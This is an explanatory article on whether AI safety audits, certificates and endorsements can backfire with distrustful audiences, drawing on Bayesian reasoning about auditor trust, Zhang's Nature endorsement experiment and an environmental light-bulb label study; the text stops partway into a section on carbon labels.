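# Can AI safety endorsements and certifications backfire with distrustful audiences?

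## What endorsements and certificates are meant to do, and what counts as backfire

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments that buy or regulate them, increasingly use outside audits, safety certificates and published documentation to show that the systems deserve trust. Few people who use a chatbot, or whose loan applications are screened by software, can test the system themselves, so most have to rely on someone else's word, which helps only if they believe whoever gives it. Experiments on political endorsements, product labels, regulators and vaccines have shown that an institution's approval can persuade one group and drive another away, although in many of them it did not drive anyone away.

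An *endorsement* is a public statement by a person or institution that something or someone deserves support or trust. Examples include a dentist recommending a toothpaste in an advertisement and a newspaper backing a candidate for mayor. An endorsement does not require any testing.

A *certification* is a more formal statement, usually with a seal or document, that a product or organisation met a stated standard. The safety mark on the underside of a kettle is a familiar example. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, which come from separate certification bodies. ISO uses *accreditation* to mean an independent body's formal recognition of a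 certifier. Someone who relies on the kettle's mark therefore relies on the certifier and, usually without knowing it, on whoever vouched for the certifier.

A *third-party audit* is an examination of a system or company by a body that is neither its maker nor its customer, as when an accounting firm goes through a charity's books. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), classifies examiners by their interest in the thing they examine. A first party provides it, a second party uses it or represents its users, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. By these definitions, a consultant whom the company hires and controls is a first party, and a regulator acting for consumers is a second party. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, meaning freedom from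 another organisation's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the result. An audit firm that no AI developer controls meets the definition of independence, but the public may reasonably doubt its impartiality if its next contract depends on a favourable report.

A *model card* is a developer's report on what an AI model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. A *system card* does the same for a whole product, including the software around the model. For example, a company that sells transcription software might publish a card that lists the accents it tested and warns that errors double in a noisy room. Readers have to decide how far to believe a company's account of its own product.

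*Assurance* is the practice of giving others justified confidence in a system through testing, audit, certification and disclosure. In air travel, for example, the manufacturer flies test flights, outside inspectors examine the design, an authority issues a certificate, and investigators publish what they learn from accidents. Because the confidence must be justified, a certificate that persuades people to trust an unsafe system has failed as assurance. An audience that ignores a worthless certificate has reacted correctly, so resistance alone does not show that the audience has made a mistake.

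### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a city buys an AI system to sort emergency calls, and an audit firm certifies it as safe. Surveys before and after the announcement could show any of four disappointing results.

*Weaker persuasion* means the endorsement moves one group in the intended direction, but less than it moves others. Residents who trust the audit firm might go from 50% to 70% confidence in the system, while residents who distrust the firm go from 30% to 33%.

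An endorsement has a *polarising effect* when it widens the gap between two groups, whether or not either group moves in the wrong direction. In the same invented figures, the gap grows from 20 points to 37. A headline could truthfully report that the certificate divided the public, even though both groups became more confident.

*Message backfire* means that an endorsement moves the audience's belief about the endorsed thing in the opposite direction from the one intended. In this example, the figure for distrustful residents would drop from 30% to, say, 20%, and the city would have done better with them by saying nothing.

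*Endorser backfire* means that the endorsement lowers the audience's trust in the body that gave it. People may trust the audit firm less without changing their opinion of the call-sorting system. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports roughly this pattern among Donald Trump's supporters after the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden.

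Message backfire hurts the product, while endorser backfire hurts the next certificate, including one for a system that really is safe. Weaker persuasion may do no harm beyond the money spent on the audit. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a comparison group that saw no endorsement, and they need to measure belief about the product separately from trust in the endorser. Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into *standard deviations* (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect of 0.2 SD usually counts as small and one of 0.8 SD as large.

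### How far an endorsement should move a listener

Probability theory supplies a rule for how much an endorsement ought to change someone's mind. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

posterior odds of safety = prior odds of safety × P(endorsed | safe) / P(endorsed | unsafe)

The prior odds describe what the listener believed before hearing the endorsement, and the posterior odds describe what the listener should believe afterwards. P(endorsed | safe) is the probability that the endorsement would appear if the product were safe. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the listener thinks the endorsement is if the product is safe than if it is unsafe. A ratio above 1 raises confidence that the product is safe, a ratio of 1 changes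 nothing, and a ratio below 1 lowers that confidence. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) uses the same rule in logarithmic form, where the listener adds the logarithm of the ratio to the logarithm of the prior odds.

A listener's trust in an auditor affects their estimate of how much more often it passes safe systems than unsafe ones. An honest auditor might pass 90% of safe systems and, by mistake, 10% of unsafe ones, while a captured auditor, one who has come to serve the companies it examines, would pass everything. The listener cannot see which kind of auditor issued the certificate.

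Suppose a listener thinks the system is 50% likely to be safe and the auditor 80% likely to be honest. If the system is safe, the probability of a pass is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The likelihood ratio is 0.92 / 0.28, or about 3.3, so a pass raises the listener's odds that the system is safe from 1 to 3.3, a probability of about 77%. The same calculation applies to a sceptic who starts at 10% on safety and 50% on honesty.

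| | Trusting listener | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is safe, before | 50% | 10% |
| Belief that the auditor is honest, before | 80% | 50% |
| P(endorsed, if safe) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| P(endorsed, if unsafe) | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Belief that the system is safe, after | 77% | 16% |
| Belief that the auditor is honest, after | 67% | 15% |

The last row comes from applying the rule again, this time to the auditor. A captured auditor always passes the system, while the sceptic thinks an honest one would pass it with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A pass therefore lowers the sceptic's belief that the auditor is honest from 50% to about 15%.

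The certificate made both listeners more confident in the system, but it moved the sceptic less, widened the gap between them from 40 points to about 61, and somewhat reduced both listeners' trust in the auditor. Of the four outcomes, only message backfire did not occur. Part of the wider gap is unrelated to trust. If the sceptic had trusted the auditor as much as the other listener did, the sceptic would have reached about 27%, and the gap would still have grown by 10 points, because the same likelihood ratio moves a middling belief further than an extreme one. A polarising effect measured in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that anyone distrusts the endorser.

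It is ordinary for a listener to come to believe a claim slightly more while trusting its speaker much less. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give the example of someone who announces that the Earth is flat. The hearer should find the idea very slightly more likely than before, and the speaker less reliable. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a text message asking for money, which makes the recipient worry about the sender if the sender is a relative and suspect a scam if the sender is an acquaintance. Unlikely messages make people suspicious of their source, and to someone who thinks AI systems are mostly unsafe, a statement that one is safe is an unlikely message.

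The loss of trust also weakens the auditor's later certificates. Suppose the same auditor now certifies a different system, which the sceptic also thinks is 10% likely to be safe. With trust at 15%, the new certificate raises that estimate only to about 11%, whereas the first certificate raised it to 16%. A refusal would have increased trust. In this example a captured auditor never refuses, so failing a single system would prove the auditor honest. Real auditors could stage a refusal, so it would not be perfect proof, but a record of refusing certificates would clearly help an auditor persuade sceptics.

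The trusting listener's drop from 80% to 67% depends more heavily on the assumption that a bad auditor passes everything. If a bad auditor instead passed half of all systems at random, a pass would leave the listener's trust in the auditor unchanged, or raise it if the listener already thought the system was probably safe.

### Why distrust alone does not reverse the effect

With the pass rates above, the likelihood ratio is 9 with complete trust, 3.3 with 80% trust, 1.7 with 50% trust, and exactly 1 with no trust. An audience with no trust believes the auditor passes everything, so the certificate carries no information and gives them no reason to change their minds. Distrust of this kind weakens the effect of an endorsement but does not reverse it.

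Early persuasion research found a similar pattern. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale made a central topic of *source credibility*, which is how competent and honest an audience thinks a speaker is. Crano and Riffat's *The Demise of Trust* describes the two parts of credibility in the group's work as expertise, the perceived ability to provide valid information, and trustworthiness, the perceived motive for providing it. A speaker who stands to gain from the audience's agreement loses credibility, even if they are an expert.

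*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the best-known experiment, which gave Yale history students articles on four current controversies and varied only the source named at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. The main analysis covered 61 students who answered questionnaires before, immediately after and four weeks after reading. Credible sources produced a net shift in 23.0% of cases and distrusted sources in 6.6%, counting changes towards the article's position minus changes away from it.

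On one topic, a steel shortage, the distrusted source produced a net shift of −3.8%, which looks like a small message backfire but amounts to one reader out of 26. When Hovland and Weiss sorted the sources by each student's own rating instead of by the experimenters' choice, the figure for that topic became +7.4%. Four weeks later, the students had moved away from the credible sources and towards the distrusted ones, until agreement with the two was almost equal, probably because they no longer connected the argument with its source. The study had no neutral source for comparison, as Hovland and Weiss pointed out, so it cannot show whether a trusted name makes a message more persuasive or a distrusted name makes it less so. A later experiment by Brewer and Crano, from 1968, is consistent with these results. Crano and Riffat report that its low-credibility sources had a negligible effect,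 however far the message was from the audience's own view.

More recent work looks at bias, which is closer to what people suspect of a captured auditor. In Young and de-Wit's model, a fully biased speaker supports whatever suits their side, true or not, and a speaker without expertise answers at random. Either can be useless to the listener, but neither can move belief away from the position they support. To test the model, Young and de-Wit had 145 British participants read invented conversations in which a character learned a source's view of a government policy. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and sided with the government, the opposition or neither. Participants judged what the character ought to believe. Experts persuaded more than non-experts, and neutral sources more than biased ones. Biased sources persuaded more when they spoke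 against their own side than when they spoke for it. The model's predictions accounted for about 95% of the variation in average answers between conditions.

The result about speaking against one's own side suggests that an audit pass from a known critic of the AI industry should count for more than one from a supporter. The critic seldom passes an unsafe system, so their pass is stronger evidence that the system is safe. However, the study set its conversations in a fictional country to keep out real party loyalties, so it shows how people reason about bias when they have no stake in the answer.

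### What it takes for approval to count against a product

Message backfire requires a likelihood ratio below 1, which means the listener must think the endorsement is more likely to appear on an unsafe product than on a safe one. Suppose a listener believes that an auditor passes 60% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones, perhaps because the developers with the most to hide pay best. The ratio is then 0.6 / 0.9, so the endorsement lowers a 50% belief that the system is safe to 40%. That is a strong belief to hold about an auditor. A listener who is unsure whether the auditor is this kind or the honest one from the earlier example will still become more confident that the system is safe, unless they think the bad kind is more than about 73% likely.

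Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people ever treat a source's word as evidence for the opposite. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random, so the listener ignores it. In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model, a source can also be *anti-reliable*, meaning wrong more often than right, and the listener then takes its word as evidence for the opposite. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested both models in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. Participants rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, learned who had made it, and rated it again. In one item, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict claimed that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.84 points in a first experiment with 99 people and by 2.23 in a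 second with 79. Unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.72 and 1.73 points, roughly half a standard deviation and a full standard deviation.

These results are the best evidence against the claim that distrust only shrinks an endorsement's effect, but there is another possible explanation. Participants first rated a claim with no speaker attached, and may have assumed that it came from somebody sensible. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove that assumed support, even if participants did not treat the addict's word as evidence of the opposite (anti-reliability). A third experiment, which did not ask for a first rating, pointed towards anti-reliability, but Collins and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion from it.

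If people do treat some sources as anti-reliable, repeated messages could make ordinary distrust worse. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents who followed Olsson's rules, shared their opinions and adjusted their trust in one another. Once an agent's trust in a source drops below one half, every further message from that source moves the agent's belief away from what the message claims. In some runs the group split into camps that stayed opposed, even though no agent had a motive to reach a particular answer.

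Suspicion can also make a glowing endorsement less useful than a modest one. Bhui and Gershman, in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, asked 852 people how inclined they would be to buy earbuds with mostly three-, four- or five-star reviews. They then told them that the retailer hosting the reviews also made the earbuds. Extra stars now helped less, and for 142 participants (16.7%), higher ratings had a negative effect in some cases. Their model explains why. If half of all reviews are fake and most fakes award five stars, the expected quality of a five-star product is 3.4 and that of a four-star product is 3.5. Both are still above the average of 3 for a product the buyer knows nothing about, so in the model even a suspicious five-star rating is better than none. An auditor's perfect score could likewise persuade less than a good score with some faults listed but more than no score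 at all, in which case it would not have backfired.

Message backfire can happen without distrust. Bhui and Gershman describe an effect known in psychology as faint praise, in which listeners who hear only weak support from a well-informed speaker infer that the speaker had nothing better to offer. Suppose an auditor whom everyone trusts gives a gold seal to 70% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones, and a silver seal to 20% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones. Someone who knows these rates and initially thinks a system is 50% likely to be safe should lower that estimate to 33% on seeing a silver seal. Someone who has never heard of the gold seal may well be reassured.

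A message can also reveal a risk that the listener had not thought of. This is one possible reason for the result Nicholson reported in *When Pro-Vaccine Messaging Backfires*, from a study of forceful vaccine advice. In such cases, the endorsement changes the prior before the likelihood ratio applies. For example, a resident might be 95% sure that the city's call-sorting system is safe, then read that auditors have cleared it of ignoring callers with strong accents. The thought that it might have ignored them lowers the resident's confidence to 70%. At the trusting listener's ratio of 3.3, the certificate raises that confidence to only 88%.

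## A science journal endorses a presidential candidate

In the weeks before the US presidential election of November 2020, several scientific and medical journals took positions on the candidates. On 6 October the editors of Nature (2020), a British weekly and one of the world's most cited scientific journals, wrote that science and politics are inseparable and promised more coverage of politics. The following week's issue carried an editorial titled *Why Nature supports Joe Biden for US president* (Nature, 2020). The editors criticised President Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and his withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. They called Biden the country's "best hope" of repairing the damage to science (quoted in The Hill, *Scientific journal 'Nature' endorses Biden*, 2020).

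*Scientific American* had endorsed Biden a month before *Nature* did, its first presidential endorsement in 175 years. It reported that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had called the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" but did not name a candidate to vote for. *Nature* had already endorsed Barack Obama in 2012, according to CAMD's *'Science is political'*.

### Zhang's experiment

Floyd Jiuyun Zhang, then at Stanford's business school, tested how learning of the endorsement affected people. Zhang publicly registered the analysis plan, then ran the experiment online from 28 July to 10 August 2021, about nine months after the election. The sample was 4,260 American adults who had passed an attention check.

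Half of the participants read that *Nature*'s editorial board had endorsed Biden, that Trump's pandemic response had been "disastrous", and that Biden would listen to science and handle the pandemic better. This wording comes from the survey form attached to Zhang's *Political Endorsements by Scientific Organizations Reduce Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2022), an earlier version of the paper. A screenshot of the editorial and a link to it followed. The control group read about *Nature*'s 2019 redesign, including its new logo, in the same layout. Both messages reminded readers that *Nature* is among the most prestigious scientific journals, so that reminder cannot explain any difference between the groups. Zhang excluded 375 people who preferred neither Biden nor Trump from the analysis, leaving 3,885 participants (2,349 Biden supporters and 1,536 Trump supporters).

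Participants rated how informed and how unbiased they thought *Nature*'s editors were, and then compared Biden and Trump on the pandemic and on the use of science. Zhang then offered them free articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading quickly. They could ask for an article from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American medical centre) or news websites, any combination of these, or none. The effects below are differences between people who read about the endorsement and people who read about the redesign.

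| Effect of the endorsement message, in SD | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is informed | −0.854 | +0.108 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.633 | +0.045 |
| Asked for *Nature*'s vaccine article | −0.285 | +0.048 |
| US scientists are informed | −0.130 | +0.049 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.161 | +0.016 |
| Biden would have handled COVID better in 2020 | +0.056 | +0.045 |
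| Trump would be handling COVID better in 2021 | −0.024 | −0.017 |
| Biden makes better use of science | +0.045 | +0.014 |

Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* fell by amounts that are large or nearly large by the usual standards. In the control group, 37.1% of them asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement. This shows that fewer of them wanted information about vaccines from *Nature*, but not that they went without it, since they could still choose the Mayo Clinic's article. Their trust in US scientists in general also fell, but by much less.

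Biden supporters' rating of *Nature* as informed rose by only 0.108 SD, and their other changes were not statistically significant. In an electorate split evenly between the two camps, the loss among Trump supporters would have outweighed this gain, and the average rating would have dropped by about 0.37 SD.

The endorsement also widened the gap between Trump and Biden supporters' opinions of *Nature*. In the control group, Trump supporters rated the journal 0.387 SD lower than Biden supporters did on being informed. Among people who had read about the endorsement, the gap was about 1.35 SD, three and a half times as wide. The gap in ratings of the journal as unbiased doubled.

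Trump supporters changed their minds more about the editors' knowledge than about their fairness, which is a little odd, since taking sides in an election looks like evidence of bias. They may have already doubted the journal's fairness, so that opinion had less room to drop. Or they may have thought the editors were mistaken about Trump and judged them less competent for it.

### Learning something new about the journal

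Zhang considered two explanations for the lost trust. Trump supporters may have learned something new about *Nature* from the message and revised their opinion of the journal, much as the updating rule prescribes. Or the message may have worked by *priming*, which means bringing a thought to mind without telling someone anything new. Someone who has just read about politics may give a more negative answer to the next question and return to their usual opinion by the evening.

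The two explanations predict different patterns. News should have the most effect on people it surprises, because anyone who already assumed that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate has taken that into account. Priming should affect everyone about equally, because everyone sees the same reminder. Before showing either message, Zhang therefore asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed someone in 2020. Among Trump supporters who had answered "not likely at all", the loss of trust was two to three times as large as among those who had answered "they definitely did". The relationship held across the whole five-point scale, for both measures of trust.

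This favours learning but does not rule out priming. Zhang could not assign expectations at random, and people who expected the endorsement may already have had a low opinion of the journal, and so less trust to lose. Those who were certain also lost some trust. Learning alone would not predict that, unless they were guessing or the editors' reasons annoyed them more than the endorsement itself. Learning probably accounts for much of the effect. If it does, the loss should last longer than a passing mood, but nobody has checked.

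### Opinions of the candidates stayed put

The editorial was meant to help Biden. The experiment asked about the subjects the editors had raised, which gave the editorial a good chance to help him. All six estimates in the last three rows of the table favour Biden, but they are tiny, and none is clearly different from zero. Zhang's statistical comparison favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by factors of about 50 to 940, depending on the question.

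Zhang therefore distinguishes this result from the backfire effects that political scientists have described, in which opposing information strengthens people's existing opinions on the subject of the message. Trump supporters thought less of *Nature* after reading that it opposed Trump, but their opinion of Trump did not improve. The endorsement produced endorser backfire and a polarising effect, but no message backfire.

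Opinions of the candidates had little room to move in either direction. In the control group, the two camps stood more than 1.6 SD apart on every question about Biden and Trump, and both camps had already watched the two men deal with the pandemic. People's opinions of a product they have never thought about might be easier to change.

Endorsements can change votes in other settings. In *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), Chiang and Knight found that voters were more likely to support a candidate after a newspaper endorsed them, but that a Democrat gained less from a left-leaning paper's endorsement than from a neutral or right-leaning paper's. An endorsement from the expected side was weaker evidence, as with the biased sources in Young and de-Wit's experiment.

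### How solid the finding is

Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalyzed Zhang's data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and obtained the same results, with trivial exceptions. The loss of trust in *Nature* also appeared under other methods of analysis, but they found weaker evidence that trust in scientists generally had fallen. Because they used the same participants, their work confirms the calculations but does not show that a new sample would respond the same way. Zhang's pilot study, in May 2021, had found similar effects.

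In the referees' reports, which the publisher released as Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee raised the more basic objection that Zhang had shown that an endorsement can reduce trust, but not that this one did so in 2020 or that others will. Zhang agreed and softened the conclusion. Zhang also withdrew a suggestion that the effects were likely to last, because the experiment had measured them only once, minutes after people read the message. The referee expected similar effects for scientific organisations but noted that nobody had tested this, and Zhang replaced "organizations" with "journals" in most of the paper.

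### Policy advocacy, party signals and credibility

Scientists seem to lose less credibility when they speak up on public questions without supporting a candidate. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single post from his Facebook page, as one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The posts covered six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reported that neither his credibility nor that of his colleagues suffered with five of the six posts. The exception was a post in favour of nuclear power.

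Zhang reconciles the two studies with a scale proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner. At the low end, scientists describe their findings. Towards the high end, their own values play a larger part, and Donner expected the risk to their credibility to grow. Supporting a climate policy falls somewhere in the middle, and telling people how to vote is close to the top. The scale fits both results, but the studies differ in other ways too. Kotcher's team tested one unknown scientist in 2014, while Zhang tested a famous journal after a bitter election. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) also quotes Donner warning against treating Kotcher's result as a "green light" for scientists to say anything.

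A later study of academics on social media found a larger penalty. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined the posts of 97,737 American academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. Of these academics, 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, against 7% of ordinary American users. The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included real political tweets. Respondents rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. They rated moderately Republican scientists 9% less credible and moderately Democratic ones 7% less. The main results were the same in a second sample of 2,000 people.

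Those averages combine Democratic and Republican respondents, who reacted differently. Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally and Republican-leaning ones lower. Republican respondents generally trusted moderately Republican scientists most, the most conservative ones somewhat less, and Democratic-leaning ones least. More broadly, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that most respondents in most countries agreed that scientists should take a larger part in society and policymaking. But someone who wants scientists to advise ministers may not want journals to endorse candidates.

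Endorsers may sometimes lose trust even among people who share their politics. Stewart-Williams, in *Should Scientific Organizations Endorse*, cites research by Cory Clark and colleagues that found this for institutions that became political. But Zhang saw no such loss among Biden supporters.

### The journals' defence

*Nature* published a commentary on Zhang's study in March 2023, and its editors responded in an editorial. According to Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023), they accepted that endorsements might have downsides but said that "inaction has costs, too". They said that they rarely endorse candidates but would do so again when a candidate has a record of causing harm, dismisses facts or threatens scholars' independence. They also argued that science must speak out against a retreat from reason even when an endorsement persuades nobody.

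In a reply quoted by Reason, Zhang disputed the part about inaction, writing that silence does harm only if speaking would have helped, and that the experiment suggested it would not have. This is a fair answer to an editor who hopes to change opinions, though the experiment measured views of the candidates' competence well after the election, not votes. It does not address the view that the journal has a duty to speak whatever the result. The Washington Policy Center's *Editors of the journal Nature follow the evidence* rejects such a duty when speaking damages science and helps nobody. *Science shouldn't be political* allows rare exceptions when political involvement helps science more than the lost trust harms it.

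*Nature*'s editors were not persuaded, and ran an editorial in favour of Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. National Review complained about it in *"Nature" Editorial Attacks Trump Because He Ignored "Scientific Consensus"* (2024). *Scientific American* also endorsed Harris, in *Vote for Kamala Harris to Support Science, Health and the Environment*.

### From a candidate to a safety certificate

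A certificate should damage trust in its issuer less than an endorsement of a candidate does. *Nature*'s editors passed judgement on a man many of the participants had voted for. An auditor who certifies an emergency-call system reports that it met a standard, and hardly anyone feels as strongly about such a system as about a president. If people lose trust in a source when it contradicts what they firmly believe, most certificates give them little reason to distrust the issuer. A certificate belongs near the bottom of Donner's scale, although it still depends on a judgement about values, because whoever wrote the standard had to decide how much risk the public should bear.

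The difference shrinks when the subject of the certificate is politically partisan. In another experiment, Alabrese and colleagues compared economists who shared politically charged research with economists who declared a political allegiance. Sharing the research was enough to lower an economist's credibility with respondents whose politics it did not suit. A technical finding can therefore reduce trust in its author even without a partisan statement. An experiment on a safety finding by the US Environmental Protection Agency is an even closer parallel to a certificate.

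Zhang's result applies more directly to what certifiers do outside their certificates. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement requested *Nature*'s articles on vaccines less often, even though the articles had nothing to do with the election. If an audit firm endorsed a candidate, the other side's voters might stop reading its technical reports, without necessarily disbelieving every claim in them. Zhang also showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and reminded those in the endorsement group of the journal's support for Biden. The reminder made no measurable difference to what either camp believed about the climate or about the scientists' agreement. Opinions on climate change were already far apart, so a loss of influence would have been hard to detect, but this was the study's only test of whether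 people became less likely to believe the endorser's next factual claim.

How long the damage lasts matters more for a certifier than for a newspaper, because people may consult a certificate months after it was issued. The effect of a journal's endorsement might fade within weeks, as the effect of the named source did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, or it might last because news coverage keeps reminding people of the endorsement. Zhang also suspects that the spillover to scientists in general depended on *Nature*'s fame as a representative of science. If so, a little-known audit firm might damage only its own reputation.

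Scientists signed a petition about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Pielke argues in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that the petition made it impossible to get authoritative expert advice on the plan, and that an independent assessment, which might have been valuable, never appeared.

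## An environmental label on a light bulb

Trump supporters who learned of *Nature*'s endorsement lost trust in the journal, but a label can also put people off when there is no endorser to distrust. *Political Ideology Affects Energy-Efficiency Attitudes and Choices* (Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick, 2013) reports an experiment in which a "Protect the Environment" sticker made some Americans less willing to buy an energy-saving light bulb. The sticker carried a slogan, so buyers had no test result or auditor to doubt.

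The researchers first surveyed 657 American adults aged 19 to 81 to find out what divides people over energy efficiency. Participants rated how much they valued three benefits (lower carbon emissions, less dependence on foreign oil and lower energy bills) and said how strongly they favoured investing in energy-efficient technology. The more conservative they were, the less they favoured it, mainly because they cared less about carbon emissions. The other two benefits appealed more evenly across the political range. The survey could not show whether mentioning carbon emissions would change what people bought.

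The second study tested that with 210 people, according to *Environmental Labels May Discourage Conservatives from Buying Energy-Efficient Products*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. Each participant received $2 to spend on a bulb and kept the change. All were told that a compact fluorescent (CFL) bulb, the usual energy-saving type at the time, lasts 9,000 hours longer than an ordinary incandescent one and cuts energy costs by 75%. Some saw the CFL bulb with the environmental sticker and others with a blank one. The CFL bulb cost $1.50 and the ordinary bulb 50 cents for some participants, while both cost 50 cents for others.

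When the CFL bulb cost more than the other bulb and had a blank sticker, most liberals and conservatives chose it, at about the same rate. With an environmental sticker, moderates and conservatives chose it less often. According to Greentech Media's *Don't Pitch the Environmental Value of Your Light Bulb to Conservatives*, only 30% of conservatives bought the more expensive bulb when it carried the environmental message. When the two bulbs cost the same, all but one participant chose the CFL bulb, with either sticker.

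### What the purchase came to mean

Conservatives who had refused the labelled bulb still named the CFL as the one that would save more money over time when the researchers asked them afterwards, Gromet told Handwerk (2013) in *Pro-Environment Light Bulb Labeling Turns Off Conservatives, Study Finds*. She suggested that they passed it up because the sticker made it stand for a value they did not want to be identified with. The sticker affected purchases, but it is not known to have moved anyone's beliefs about the bulb in the wrong direction, so strictly speaking this was not a message backfire.

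An example with invented figures shows how one such motive could produce the results at both prices. Suppose a conservative shopper thinks the CFL bulb's future savings are worth $1.30 today. The bulb costs $1 more than the ordinary one, so buying it leaves the shopper 30 cents better off. Now suppose that buying something marked as an environmental cause feels like losing 40 cents. The labelled bulb would then leave the shopper 10 cents worse off, so the shopper buys the ordinary one. If both bulbs cost the same, the labelled CFL bulb leaves the shopper 90 cents better off, so the shopper buys it.

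The same figures suggest why the label might not increase sales to liberals. A liberal shopper might get 40 cents' worth of satisfaction from the sticker but have been planning to buy the bulb anyway. Gromet told Handwerk that the team saw no significant boost among liberals, though she added that they would need much more data to be sure.

Greater trust would not remove the 40-cent loss. The updating rule for endorsements is about beliefs, and these shoppers already believed the bulb would save them money. An endorser with a perfect record could have confirmed the savings without making the purchase more appealing to someone who disliked what it stood for.

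Other research suggests that people do avoid things because of who else likes them. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment in which people divided small sums of real money among charities. Some participants had learned that their least-liked political party, their favourite party or both favoured a particular charity, while others had no political information. This information changed how participants felt about the charities and how likely they were to donate, an effect the researchers called "political contamination". A disliked party's approval does not make a charity's work worse, just as the sticker did not reduce the bulb's savings.

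### Whether politics was the reason

The sticker seems to have reduced purchases over most of the political range, although press coverage presented the result as a story about conservatives. In a Washington Examiner column, Tim Carney pointed out that the paper's chart showed moderate liberals and centrists, as well as conservatives, becoming less likely to buy the more expensive bulb. Mother Jones checked the chart and agreed. The line for the labelled bulb fell below the line for the unlabelled one about halfway along the liberal side of the scale, so only strong liberals became more likely to buy.

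Carney suggested instead that shoppers, who know little about a product before they buy it, may reasonably guess that a seller who stresses its environmental merits is making up for poor performance. This inference resembles the faint-praise effect. Liberals would then differ from conservatives only in accepting the sacrifice more readily. Jacquelyn Ottman, a marketing consultant whom Handwerk interviewed, also thought that factors besides politics were probably involved, since many people still believed that green products worked badly and cost too much.

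Carney's account explains why moderate liberals might have hesitated, which a dislike of environmentalism can't easily explain. Participants learned about lifespan and running costs, which would not have reassured anyone worried about the quality of the light. The choices at equal prices fit both explanations, because a shopper might accept slightly worse light or an unwelcome slogan in return for a 75% saving. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to ask buyers how well they expected the labelled bulb to work, or show them both bulbs lit. Both motives may have contributed.

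The experiment was small. If participants were split about evenly among the four combinations of price and sticker, only about 50 people were offered the labelled bulb at the higher price, and only some of them were conservative. The 30% figure and the exact point where the two lines cross are therefore based on few people, though the direction of the overall pattern is more secure.

The choice of product may matter too. By 2013 the United States was phasing in efficiency standards for light bulbs, and Handwerk reported that consumers kept complaining and that Congress had decided to cut funding for enforcement. In a survey described in Scientific American's *Liberals May be More Morally Invested on Climate*, Republicans were at least as likely as Democrats to have taken every listed energy-saving measure except buying efficient bulbs. Conservatives in the experiment were willing to buy the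 CFL bulb when it had no label, so they did not object to the technology itself. But the sticker may have reminded them of the dispute over bulbs, which they would not have associated with, say, attic insulation.

### Carbon grades on groceries

Later experiments with other products have mostly found that environmental information has less effect on conservatives but does not drive them away. The closest comparison is *Which Consumers Change Their Food Choices in Response to Carbon Footprint Labels?* (Lenk, Chandon and Doshi, 2025), which reports two experiments with larger samples and publicly registered plans. The labels graded each product's carbon footprint from a green A to a red E.

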